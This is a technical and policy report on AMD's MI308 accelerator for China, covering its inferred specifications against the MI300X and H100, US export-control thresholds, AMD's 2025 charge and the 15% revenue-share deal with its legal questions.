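# AMD's MI308 accelerator for China and its performance against the MI300X and H100

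## The MI300X, the H100 and the export limits of 2022 and 2023

The MI308 is a data-centre accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models. The US company AMD derived it from its larger MI300X by reducing how much arithmetic the chip can do. AMD made it to sell in China after the United States limited exports of fast AI chips there in October 2022 and tightened the limits in October 2023.

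This report compares the MI308 with two better-documented chips, the MI300X and the H100. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023. NVIDIA, AMD's larger rival, announced the H100 in 2022. The H100 comes in several versions, and "H100" here always means the SXM version with 80 GB of memory.

### What the specifications measure

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Peak compute is the number of these operations a chip could do per second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle, a rate real programs don't reach. It is usually measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations per second, where one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations.

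The MI300X figure can be calculated from the chip's specifications. AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture lists 2,048 16-bit operations per clock tick for each compute unit, the repeated block of arithmetic hardware. The chip has 304 active compute units and a top clock speed of 2.1 billion ticks per second, so its peak rate is 304 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion, or about 1,307 trillion operations per second.

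The "16-bit" matters because peak compute depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. FP8 is less precise, but it halves the storage and doubles the throughput, as NVIDIA (2022) explained when it introduced the H100.

Both companies also advertise figures twice as high for "sparse" data. On AMD's hardware, this doubling requires at least two zeros in every group of four values, a pattern that many models lack. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists only the doubled figures, 1,979 TFLOPS in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8. The University of Tübingen's *H100* documentation confirms that the values without sparsity are half of these, and Lockwood gives them as 989.4 and 1,978.9. The table uses these lower figures for the H100 and those from AMD's data sheet for the MI300X.

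| | MI300X | H100 | MI300X relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak compute, without sparsity | 1,307 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 1.32 times |
| FP8 peak compute, without sparsity | 2,615 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 1.32 times |
| Memory capacity | 192 GB | 80 GB | 2.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.58 times |
| Links to other accelerators | 896 GB/s | 900 GB/s | about equal |
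| Maximum power | 750 W | 700 W | 1.07 times |

On paper, then, the MI300X is ahead on everything except the links, and its lead is widest in memory.

Memory capacity determines which models fit on a chip. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, must stay in memory while it runs, and each takes two bytes in FP16. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore take 140 GB, which fits on one MI300X but requires two H100s. Converting the parameters to FP8 lets them fit on one H100, but leaves only 10 GB of its 80 GB for everything else.

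Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. It matters because of how a language model produces text. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and apply it to many tokens. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

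A rough calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model on an MI300X shows how different the two stages are. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations. A prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore requires 280 trillion, which take about 0.21 seconds at peak FP16 compute. Reading all the parameters once takes only about 0.026 seconds, so compute limits the speed of this stage. For each token of the answer, reading the parameters still takes 0.026 seconds, but the arithmetic takes only about 0.0001. Halving the chip's compute would therefore double the time needed to process the prompt, but a single user would hardly notice a change in the speed of the answer.

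The contrast between prefill and decode is smaller when an operator serves many users at once, because one pass over the parameters can then produce a token for each of them. At peak compute and bandwidth, an MI300X would need about 250 simultaneous users, and an H100 about 295, before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters. These estimates ignore the stored record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read during decode and which grows with the text. Including it would make bandwidth matter more. The usual rule that compute limits prefill and bandwidth limits decode is therefore a good one, but it depends on how heavily the operator loads the chip.

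### How the MI300X divides into parts

AMD builds the MI300X from twelve logic dies, separate pieces of silicon that share one package. Eight are compute dies with 40 compute units each. AMD disables two units per die so that it can use dies with small manufacturing defects, which leaves 38 active units per die and 304 in total.

The compute dies sit in pairs on top of four I/O dies, which contain a 256 MB cache and the connections to eight 24 GB memory stacks. Because the memory interface is on the I/O dies, AMD can easily cut the design down by disabling more compute units or leaving out whole compute dies, while keeping the full memory bandwidth.

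AMD already makes a related chip with fewer compute dies than the MI300X, for reasons unrelated to export rules. The MI300A, designed for supercomputers, has six compute dies and uses the remaining space for CPU cores. It has 25% less accelerator compute than the MI300X but the same 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

The H100 has a single die of 814 square millimetres. NVIDIA enables 132 of its 144 multiprocessors, which are roughly equivalent to AMD's compute units, and like AMD it could disable more. The difference between the H100's one die and the MI300X's twelve matters only under the 2023 rules, which take silicon area into account.

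### The limits of October 2022

The US Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules and grants licences. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category of controlled chips. It required a licence to export them to China and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications, which in practice is close to a ban.

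A chip fell into the category only if it met both of two thresholds. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation had to be at least 4,800, which corresponds to 300 TFLOPS in FP16 or 600 in FP8. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, was just above the first threshold, with 312 TFLOPS in FP16 for a score of 4,992.

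Because both conditions had to hold, a maker could take a chip outside the category by slowing its links to below 600 GB/s, no matter how fast the chip computed. Slower links hurt large training runs, where thousands of chips exchange results constantly, but they do much less harm when a model fits on one chip or a few.

The 600 GB/s test also excluded traffic to "volatile memories", which include an accelerator's main memory, so the MI300X's 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth would not have counted.

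### The limits of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could be nearly as good for training AI models as the chips that were. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November of that year, revised the thresholds.

The test for links between chips disappeared. (There is a small puzzle here, since the bureau told one commenter that it was retaining this test. But the revised entry for advanced chips contains no such test, and both the National Law Review and the law firm Baker McKenzie describe it as removed. It does survive in a separate entry for less powerful chips.) In its place came two quantities, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

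TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add computations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 matches the data-sheet convention of counting each computation as two operations, so one can multiply the data sheet's TFLOPS directly by the bit length. The exporter has to add up all processing units on the chip, use the figures without sparsity, and take the number format that gives the highest result.

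The MI300X's FP16 MacTOPS is 1,307.4 ÷ 2 = 653.7, which gives a score of 2 × 653.7 × 16, or about 20,900. FP8 gives the same score (2,614.9 × 8) because the operations double while the bit length halves. The H100's score is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. The MI300X therefore scores 4.4 times the 4,800 threshold, and the H100 3.3 times.

The density thresholds are meant to stop companies from avoiding the TPP limit by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. If NVIDIA had cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a Chinese buyer could order four times as many. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the whole H100's, 15,800 ÷ 814 or about 19.4, which is far above the highest density threshold of 5.92.

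For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 text works out as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement under the 2023 chip thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
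| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | None |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | None |
| Under 1,600 | Any | None |

"Advance notification" refers to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter told the government about the planned sale, and agencies had 25 days to review it and could refuse the use of the exception. Separate rules on military users and supercomputers could still block a sale marked "None". AMD had to design the MI308 around these thresholds, but the chip became subject to a licence requirement in April 2025 anyway.

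AMD could never freely export the MI300X to China. The 2023 rule had been in force for a few weeks when AMD launched the chip, and the 2022 rule would also have restricted it because of its 896 GB/s links.

### What a maker could change

TPP is proportional to the product of active compute units, operations per tick and clock speed, so a chipmaker can reduce it by lowering any of the three. To get just under 4,800, the MI300X would have to drop to 23% of its full TPP. Even two of its eight compute dies running at full speed would exceed that limit, since each contributes about 2,615.

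To get under the export limit, AMD had to slow the chip in every format, or at least in several. Switching off only the fast hardware for AI formats would not have been enough, because the exporter has to use the highest result from any format, and the MI300X is also strong at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. Its 64-bit rate without the specialised matrix hardware is 81.7 TFLOPS. Multiplied by 64, that is about 5,230, which is still over the limit.

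Density also depends on how the maker removes compute. The applicable area includes the whole of every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in nearly all advanced chips, and the definition does not subtract disabled parts. If AMD disables compute units but leaves the dies in place, the area stays the same and density falls in proportion to TPP. If it leaves out whole compute dies, the area shrinks too, so density is higher than it would be with disabled units at the same TPP.

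Large packages have an advantage here. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 3,000 square millimetres of countable silicon to avoid both licensing and notification, and one with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500. A single die the size of the H100's is too small for either, so the most it could offer without notification is a TPP just under 2,400, about 15% of the full H100's.

AMD starts from a better position because the MI300X's compute and I/O dies all use non-planar transistors, so all twelve count towards the area. The data sheet does not give their sizes, so the exact ceiling for a cut-down version cannot be calculated from AMD's published specifications alone.

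Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory capacity or bandwidth, and the memory stacks do not count toward the die area because they are not logic dies. AMD could therefore remove more than three quarters of the MI300X's compute to satisfy the 2023 thresholds and still keep all 192 GB of memory and the full 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth. The resulting chip would be much slower than an H100 at prefill, but its maximum decode speed for a single user would still be about 1.6 times the H100's.

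## The MI308's reduced compute and what it means in use

In March 2024, Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report on AMD's first known attempt to sell a chip designed for the 2023 limits. AMD had hoped the Commerce Department would clear the slower AI chip for Chinese customers, but officials told the company it was too powerful to sell without a licence, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* identified the chip as the MI309. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test* noted at the time that its specifications were unclear, and they remained so.

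The MI309's speed can't be inferred from the refusal. Its total processing performance (TPP) may have been 4,800 or more, in which case the rules automatically required a licence. It may also have been lower, because officials could refuse the notification exception for a chip under that threshold.

The MI308 is the chip AMD went on to sell. It is unclear whether AMD made it by slowing the MI309 further or developed the two in parallel. The model numbers don't indicate speed. Tom's Hardware's *AMD lists mystery MI388X AI GPU in official docs* reported that AMD's annual filing also listed an unannounced MI388X among the chips the company could not ship to China.

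### The evidence for the specifications

AMD does not seem to have published a data sheet for the MI308. Asia Times describes it as a slower MI300 that AMD engineered to fit the export thresholds, but gives no figures. After AMD's third-quarter 2025 results call, Wccftech's *AMD "Surprisingly" Receives Export Licenses for China-Specific Instinct MI308 AI Chips* still called the specifications unconfirmed.

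Some hardware databases do list full specifications, but these can be wrong. FPSBench's *AMD Radeon Instinct MI308X* gives the chip 19,456 shaders, a 2.1 GHz clock, 750 W of power and a release date of December 2023, all of which match the MI300X. At 64 shaders per compute unit, the chip would have 304 units, which at 2.1 GHz would give a TPP of about 20,900, more than four times the licensing threshold. AMD could not have sold such a chip in China without a licence, so whoever compiled the entry almost certainly copied the MI300X's figures. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* database is compiled more carefully from manufacturers' data sheets, and often leaves columns empty, but data sheets can't supply figures that AMD hasn't released.

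A better lead comes from AITER, AMD's library of optimised GPU routines, which stores tuned settings for chips with different numbers of compute units. In May 2026, the developer sunway513 (2026) proposed updating the settings for 256 units, the number AMD gives for its newer MI350X and MI355X. According to the proposal's description, the existing settings for 80 units, labelled "MI300X", are unchanged.

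But the MI300X has 304 compute units. Operators can divide it into as many as eight partitions, but an even split gives 152, 76 or 38 units, never 80. The settings therefore probably belong to a smaller chip in the same family, and the MI308 is the obvious candidate. But the description doesn't name the MI308, so its 80-unit count is an inference.

If the count of 80 units is right, AMD must have cut something else. At the MI300X's full clock of 2.1 billion ticks per second, and with 2,048 FP16 operations per unit per tick, those units would deliver about 344 trillion operations per second. That is a TPP of about 5,500, still above the 4,800 limit. To stay under the limit with the same operations per tick, the clock would have to be below about 1.83 GHz.

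The evidence on the MI308's memory comes from a press report, TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly plans to order more than 40,000 AMD MI308 chips* (2025), which credits the Chinese outlet Icsmart. The report lists 192 GB of HBM3, the same amount and type as the MI300X, and states that one card can run a 70-billion-parameter model on long texts.

Besides its parameters, a model needs memory for the key-value cache, the stored record of each conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts this cache at 42.9 GB for Llama 3 70B with a text of 128,000 tokens. Adding 140 GB of FP16 parameters gives about 183 GB, which just fits in the MI308's memory.

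TechNode doesn't give the MI308's memory bandwidth, but the chip's memory capacity suggests that it may match the MI300X's. ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*, a copy of AMD's launch release, calculates the MI300X's bandwidth as 5.3 TB/s, from an 8,192-bit connection running at 5.2 billion bits per second on each line. The MI308 has the same bandwidth if AMD kept all eight 24 GB memory stacks and their speed. AMD could have slowed the memory without reducing its capacity, but it had no reason to under the 2023 thresholds.

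| MI308 property | Best available figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Active compute units | 80 | Inferred from AMD's software, which does not name the chip |
| Clock speed | Below about 1.83 GHz | Inferred, if there are 80 units with unchanged operations per tick |
| FP16 peak compute | Below 300 TFLOPS | Inferred from the licensing threshold |
| FP8 peak compute | Below 600 TFLOPS | Inferred from the licensing threshold |
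| Memory | 192 GB of HBM3 | Reported by TechNode |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | Inferred, if AMD left the memory system uncut |
| Links to other chips and maximum power | Unknown | No reliable figure |

### Which export ceiling applies

The compute limit is the best supported of these inferences. The MI308 did not need an export licence until April 2025, so its TPP must have been below the 2023 threshold of 4,800. Its FP16 throughput was therefore less than 300 TFLOPS, which is about 23% of the MI300X's and 30% of the H100's.

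The real figure could be much lower, because a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 4,800 avoids advance notification only if it has more than 3,000 square millimetres of countable silicon. At a TPP of 2,400, half that area is enough. That limit would give the MI308 less than 150 TFLOPS in FP16, about 11% of the MI300X's figure and 15% of the H100's.

The MI300X's die area is therefore important, but the available figure is poor. EvoKernel's *AMD Instinct MI300X*, a specifications site, lists 1,017 square millimetres and 153 billion transistors. If that area covered all twelve logic dies, the chip would have about 150 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 98 million for the H100. That density is hard to believe, because the MI300X combines 5 nm silicon with less dense 6 nm silicon, as Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023)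 describes.

EvoKernel's figure more likely covers only the eight compute dies. These sit on top of the four I/O dies, which should have at least the same combined area, bringing the total to roughly 2,000 square millimetres or more.

| Assumed countable area | Density at a TPP just under 4,800 | Highest TPP without notification | Equivalent FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,017 mm² | 4.7 | 2,400 | 150 TFLOPS |
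| 2,034 mm² | 2.4 | About 3,250 | About 200 TFLOPS |
| More than 3,000 mm² | Below 1.6 | 4,800 | 300 TFLOPS |

With either of the first two areas, AMD would have had to notify the government before selling a chip close to 4,800. With 2,034 square millimetres, it could have sold one somewhat above 2,400 without notification. The calculation assumes that AMD kept every die and disabled parts of them. If it had left out half of the compute dies, the area would have shrunk to about 1,525 square millimetres, and AMD could have gone only to about 2,400 without notification.

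After the MI309 episode, AMD had a good reason to prefer a chip that needed no review, but the 80-unit lead points the other way. To keep 80 units below a TPP of 2,400, AMD would have had to clock them at less than 0.92 GHz, under half the MI300X's clock. Disabling more units would have been simpler, since 34 units at full speed would also fall just under that limit. AMD could still have chosen many slow units to save power. The evidence slightly favours a TPP above 2,400 but doesn't rule out a lower one.

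### A worked example

The effect of the cuts depends on whether a chip is processing a prompt or generating a response. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters and FP8 arithmetic needs 70 GB for its parameters, so it fits on any of the three chips if the MI308 has the reported 192 GB of memory.

At two operations per parameter per token, prefill for an 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 70 billion × 8,000 operations, or 1,120 trillion. Dividing this by each chip's FP8 peak gives the shortest possible time. Attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, adds some work.

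The minimum time for a decode step is 70 GB divided by the memory bandwidth, because the arithmetic for one user takes less than half a millisecond even at the MI308's reduced peak compute rate.

| | MI300X | H100 | MI308 at TPP 4,800 | MI308 at TPP 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak compute | 2,615 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 600 TFLOPS | 300 TFLOPS |
| Reading the 8,000-token prompt | 0.43 s | 0.57 s | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
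| One decode step for one user | 13 ms | 21 ms | 13 ms, if memory is uncut | 13 ms, if memory is uncut |
| Users at which compute limits decode | About 247 | About 295 | About 57 | About 28 |

The MI308 takes at least 4.4 times as long as the MI300X to process a prompt, but it can generate text at the same maximum speed if AMD did not cut its memory. Compared with the H100, the MI308 processes the prompt more slowly but generates text faster. For a single user, it catches up with the H100 after generating about 170 tokens at the higher ceiling, or about 410 at the lower.

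The last row of the table ignores the key-value cache. With short conversations, a busy MI308 would therefore run out of compute much sooner than the other two chips.

Long conversations change this. Based on Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for 8,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B takes about 2.6 GB in FP16, so each additional user adds about half a millisecond of memory traffic to every step. The extra arithmetic takes roughly as long at the lower compute ceiling. The MI308's memory would fill up at about 46 such users, and bandwidth would still be the limit at that point.

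An H100 has room for only three of these users after loading the parameters, so an operator would probably split the model across two or more H100s. A pair could hold about 34 users and generate at most about 720 tokens per second per chip, compared with about 1,280 for one MI308.

### Measured speed

There seem to be no published benchmarks of the MI308 itself, but tests of related accelerators show how far real speeds fall below these theoretical limits and how much those speeds depend on software.

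AMD tested the MI300X in late 2025 with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. A server with eight MI300X chips processed a 4,096-token prompt at 4,011 tokens per second, using Llama 3.1 70B with parameters compressed to about 4 bits each. That is about 566 trillion operations per second, or 5% of the eight chips' combined FP16 peak.

Decode reached 36.5 tokens per second. By default, llama.cpp gives each chip some of the model's layers, so each token passes through the chips in turn and their bandwidths don't combine. The compressed model occupies 42.5 GB, which one chip, at 5.3 TB/s, could in theory read 125 times per second. AMD's result is 29% of that rate.

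AMD also reported that the MI300X server's throughput on this model was up to 213% higher than eight H100s achieved. This implies about 1,280 tokens per second for the H100s, which would use only 2% of their combined peak FP16 compute. The MI300X has 1.32 times the H100's peak compute and 1.58 times its bandwidth, so the threefold lead mostly reflects how well llama.cpp uses each chip. The result is a poor guide to performance with other software, especially as AMD ran the test.

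Earlier comparisons were less favorable to AMD. Its own launch benchmarks showed the MI300X ahead by only 10% to 20% on some compute-heavy tasks, which SemiAnalysis judged far short of the raw specifications in *AMD MI300 Performance*. A year later, after five months of independent testing focused on training, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* that the chip's paper specifications did not represent the performance a buyer could expect. For inference (the use of a trained model), Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) found no single winner in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, as results differed between chat, document processing and reasoning.

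AMD's software has since improved considerably. AITER's documentation, as copied on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, shows throughput on the DeepSeek-R1 model rising from 6,484 to 13,704 tokens per second. *Beyond Porting* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports that newer attention routines deliver 1.2 to 4.4 times the throughput on AMD hardware. A 2024 benchmark of the MI300X is therefore a poor guide to the chip's current performance.

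Some bottlenecks lie outside the arithmetic units and the memory. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested the MI300A, a supercomputer chip with the same architecture as the MI300X. When the MI300A ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one user in plain PyTorch, a general-purpose AI framework, each decode step took 5.8 times as long as reading the parameters once. The GPU spent much of that time waiting for the CPU to launch the next routine. With vLLM, switching from FP16 to FP8 made serving only 1.13 to 1.44 times faster, although FP8 doubles peak compute.

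The MI308 would face similar delays, but they should matter less in prefill. If a routine takes the same time to launch on both chips, that delay is a smaller share of the total time on the MI308 because its arithmetic is slower. The MI308's disadvantage against the MI300X in prefill may therefore be smaller than the 4.4 to 8.7 times that peak compute suggests, though there seems to be no published test that would confirm this.

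### Where the MI308 is weak and where it is strong

The MI308 looks weakest in training, which needs a lot of compute because it processes huge numbers of tokens in parallel. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At FP16 peak, 10,000 H100s would take about 7 days to perform them, while 10,000 MI308s would take at least 24 days at the higher ceiling or 49 at the lower. Real runs take longer on either chip. A Chinese developer could make up the difference by using three to seven MI308s for every H100, but would have to buy, connect, house and power the extra chips.

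An MI308 with the MI300X's full memory beats the H100 at decode, but serving users also requires processing their prompts, which the reduced compute slows.

Combining the limits from the worked example gives an estimate for a busy server handling 8,000-token prompts. If answers average 500 tokens, an H100 in a pair needs about 1.3 seconds of its time per request, while an MI308 needs 2.3 seconds at the higher ceiling or 4.1 at the lower. The MI308 catches up only when answers reach about 2,000 tokens at the higher ceiling or 4,000 at the lower, allowing for cache growth as the model generates text.

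The MI308 is therefore a poor choice for summarising long documents in a few sentences. It suits reasoning models much better, since they often write thousands of tokens before giving an answer. An operator who also has faster chips could use those for prefill and leave decode to the MI308. This would avoid most of the MI308's weakness, but each conversation's cache would have to be moved between chips.

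NVIDIA made the same trade with the H20, which the Institute for Progress describes as a downgraded chip from the H100's generation, built to comply with the export rules. The H20 offers about 148 TFLOPS in FP16 and has 96 GB of memory at 4 TB/s. An MI308 with uncut memory would have twice the capacity, a third more bandwidth and, depending on the ceiling, about the same compute or up to twice as much.

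## The licence requirement, the $800 million charge and the revenue-share deal of 2025

The MI308 and the H20 both combined reduced compute with fast memory, so a single new restriction could cover both. On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the Reuters story in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The Commerce Department announced the requirement on 15 April and named the MI308 too, as Reuters' *US issues export licensing requirements for Nvidia, AMD chips to China* reported. A department spokesperson said the requirement covered the two chips "and their equivalents", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

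AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 16 April, describes where the licence requirement applies. It covers exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places, so a Chinese cloud company couldn't avoid it by taking delivery at a data centre in Malaysia, for example. AMD expected to apply for licences but told investors it couldn't be sure of getting them.

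### The test behind the requirement

The government sent the companies "is-informed" letters, which tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence for particular products. Unlike in 2022 and 2023, it did not publish a rule with thresholds, so outsiders have to infer the test from what the recipients disclosed.

AMD disclosed the least, since its filing names the MI308 but gives no technical criterion. NVIDIA told its investors that the requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Actual numbers came out through Intel, which also sells AI accelerators in China. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the market news site investingLive, Intel told Chinese clients that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of three levels:

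- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

If the MI308 has the MI300X's full 5,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it has 3.8 times the first level of 1,400 GB/s. It also exceeds the combined level even without counting its links to other chips. To get below 1,400 GB/s, AMD would have to run the memory at about a quarter of its speed or keep only two of the eight memory stacks, which would leave 48 GB. That chip would generate text at less than half the H100's maximum speed and would still be slow at reading prompts, so it is hard to see who would buy it.

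A bandwidth test is the most likely explanation for the licence requirement, because NVIDIA and Intel both described one and the Commerce Department grouped the MI308 with the H20, but nobody has shown that AMD's letter contained Intel's figures. That explanation weakly supports the inference that AMD left the MI308's memory alone. If AMD had cut bandwidth as deeply as compute, to 23% of the MI300X's, the chip would have had about 1,200 GB/s and might not have needed a licence. The support is weak because a chip with half the MI300X's bandwidth would also have been well over the limit.

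AMD designed the MI308 to comply with the 2023 export limits, which did not cover memory. The 2025 rules added a test of memory bandwidth, so the chip needed a licence.

The US government had already restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Chinese buyers could still get this memory as part of an H20 or MI308, at least until April 2025.

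The government told NVIDIA that the licence requirement addressed the risk that Chinese users would put the chips into a supercomputer or divert them to one. On the day of the announcement, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this had probably happened already. In a passage carried by Fidelity, it claimed that Tencent was training a large model at a site equipped with NVIDIA's H20s, which very likely violated the existing controls on supercomputers, and that DeepSeek's training system probably violated them too. The same worry could apply to AMD's MI308, since a buyer can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them, but there seems to be no public allegation that anyone has used it in this way.

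### The charge and the lost sales

AMD warned in its April filing of charges of up to about $800 million for "inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves", meaning chips and parts in stock, goods it had already agreed to buy from suppliers, and amounts set aside in its accounts for expected losses. AMD could not easily sell the MI308 elsewhere at the planned price, because customers outside China could buy the MI300X, which has more than four times the compute.

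AMD took the charge in the second quarter of 2025, and it was about as large as the company had warned. In May, AMD (2025) forecast a non-GAAP gross margin of 43% with the charge and about 54% without it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, and non-GAAP figures leave out certain items, such as stock-based pay. The results AMD (2025) reported in August matched the forecast.

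| Second quarter of 2025, non-GAAP | With the charge | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,685 million | $7,685 million |
| Gross profit | $3,326 million | $4,126 million |
| Gross margin | 43% | 54% |

Under standard accounting rules AMD made an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter. Without the charge, that would have been an operating profit of roughly $670 million. (AMD still reported net income of $872 million, but mainly because of an $834 million tax benefit that had nothing to do with the MI308.)

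Apart from the $800 million charge, AMD estimated that the licence requirement would reduce its revenue by about $700 million in the second quarter and by $1.5 billion over all of 2025. An extra $700 million would have increased its second-quarter data-centre revenue of $3.2 billion by about a fifth.

Adding the $800 million charge to the $1.5 billion in lost sales would count some of the damage twice. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000. AMD gains $5,000 if it sells the chip and loses $5,000 if it has already made the chip but can't sell it. The $10,000 difference is the value of the lost sale, which already includes the $5,000 write-off.

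At AMD's usual margin of about 54%, chips that sell for $1.5 billion would cost about $690 million to make. The $800 million charge is therefore roughly what one would expect if AMD had already built or ordered most of the MI308s it hoped to sell in the rest of the year. This inference is rough, because AMD doesn't publish the MI308's margin and could have been holding stock for 2026.

NVIDIA had far more at stake than AMD. It first warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for the H20, then booked $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). Its H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April were $4.6 billion, three times the sales AMD expected to lose in the whole year.

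A company still has the chips after taking a charge of this kind. In its second-quarter report, AMD cautioned that it might not recover the $800 million if the government refused licences, which implies that it might recover some if the government granted them. AMD later released part of the charge.

### The reversal in July

The government reversed its position within three months. In mid-July it indicated that it would approve H20 exports, and the Congressional Research Service cites a CNBC report of 15 July that AMD would also resume exports of the MI308. Fortune (2025) dates the reversal to late July and describes it as part of a trade truce with China.

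In July AMD received a promise of progress but no permission to ship. On 5 August AMD told investors that the government was still reviewing its licence applications, and it left all MI308 sales to China out of its third-quarter forecast.

### The 15% arrangement

Five days later, on 10 August, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China. An unnamed US official confirmed the share to Export Compliance Daily, whose article *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) said the deal would likely cover the H20 and the MI308.

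President Trump told reporters on 11 August that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked him to let the company sell the H20 in China, and that he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Trump said he first asked for 20% and they settled on 15%. His account concerned only NVIDIA. AMD's spokesperson did not respond to Export Compliance Daily, and it is unclear whether AMD negotiated its own terms or received NVIDIA's.

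Nobody seems to have published a written version of the revenue-share deal, though a private agreement may exist. Some career staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news, and one official there noted that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. In its report for the third quarter, AMD told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed MI308 sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

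AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a conference in San Francisco on 4 December that the company had licences to ship some MI308s to China and was prepared to pay the 15% if it did so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

AMD had a clear reason to agree, because it had already written down its existing MI308 stock. It would keep 85 cents of each dollar of sales from that stock after the government's share, with little further expense, while refusing to pay could mean selling nothing. The share would be a heavy cost on newly made chips, since 15% of revenue is about 28% of gross profit at a 54% margin.

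### The legal objections

Two provisions stand in the way of such a payment. The first is the Constitution's ban on taxing goods "exported from any State". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court has read this ban broadly and struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported goods. The Court allows user fees, which compensate the government for a service, but courts are less likely to accept a charge as a user fee if it depends on the value of the goods, as 15% of revenue does.

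The government could argue that the clause covers only goods "exported from any State". AMD's accelerators are made in Taiwan, so MI308s shipped straight from there to China would never have left an American state, and the clause might not apply. The government could also argue that a payment the companies agreed to is not a tax. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under President Biden, doubted for that reason that NVIDIA or AMD would sue, but he expected other exporters to do so if such fees became routine.

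The second provision is harder to get around. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system, forbids any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application, regardless of where the chips come from. The best defence is that the payment was separate from the licences, an argument supported by the fact that they contain no payment condition. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Biden, still thought the legal authority was murky.

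The dispute is over how much "in connection with" covers. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the phrase, so neither side can be sure of winning. Still, Trump's own account makes it difficult to argue that the payment is separate from the licence, because he described the payment as the price of releasing NVIDIA from the export restrictions. The Commerce Department did not answer Export Compliance Daily's questions about the deal, and the administration does not seem to have published a legal argument for the 15%. When it later set terms of 25%, it used an import tariff instead.

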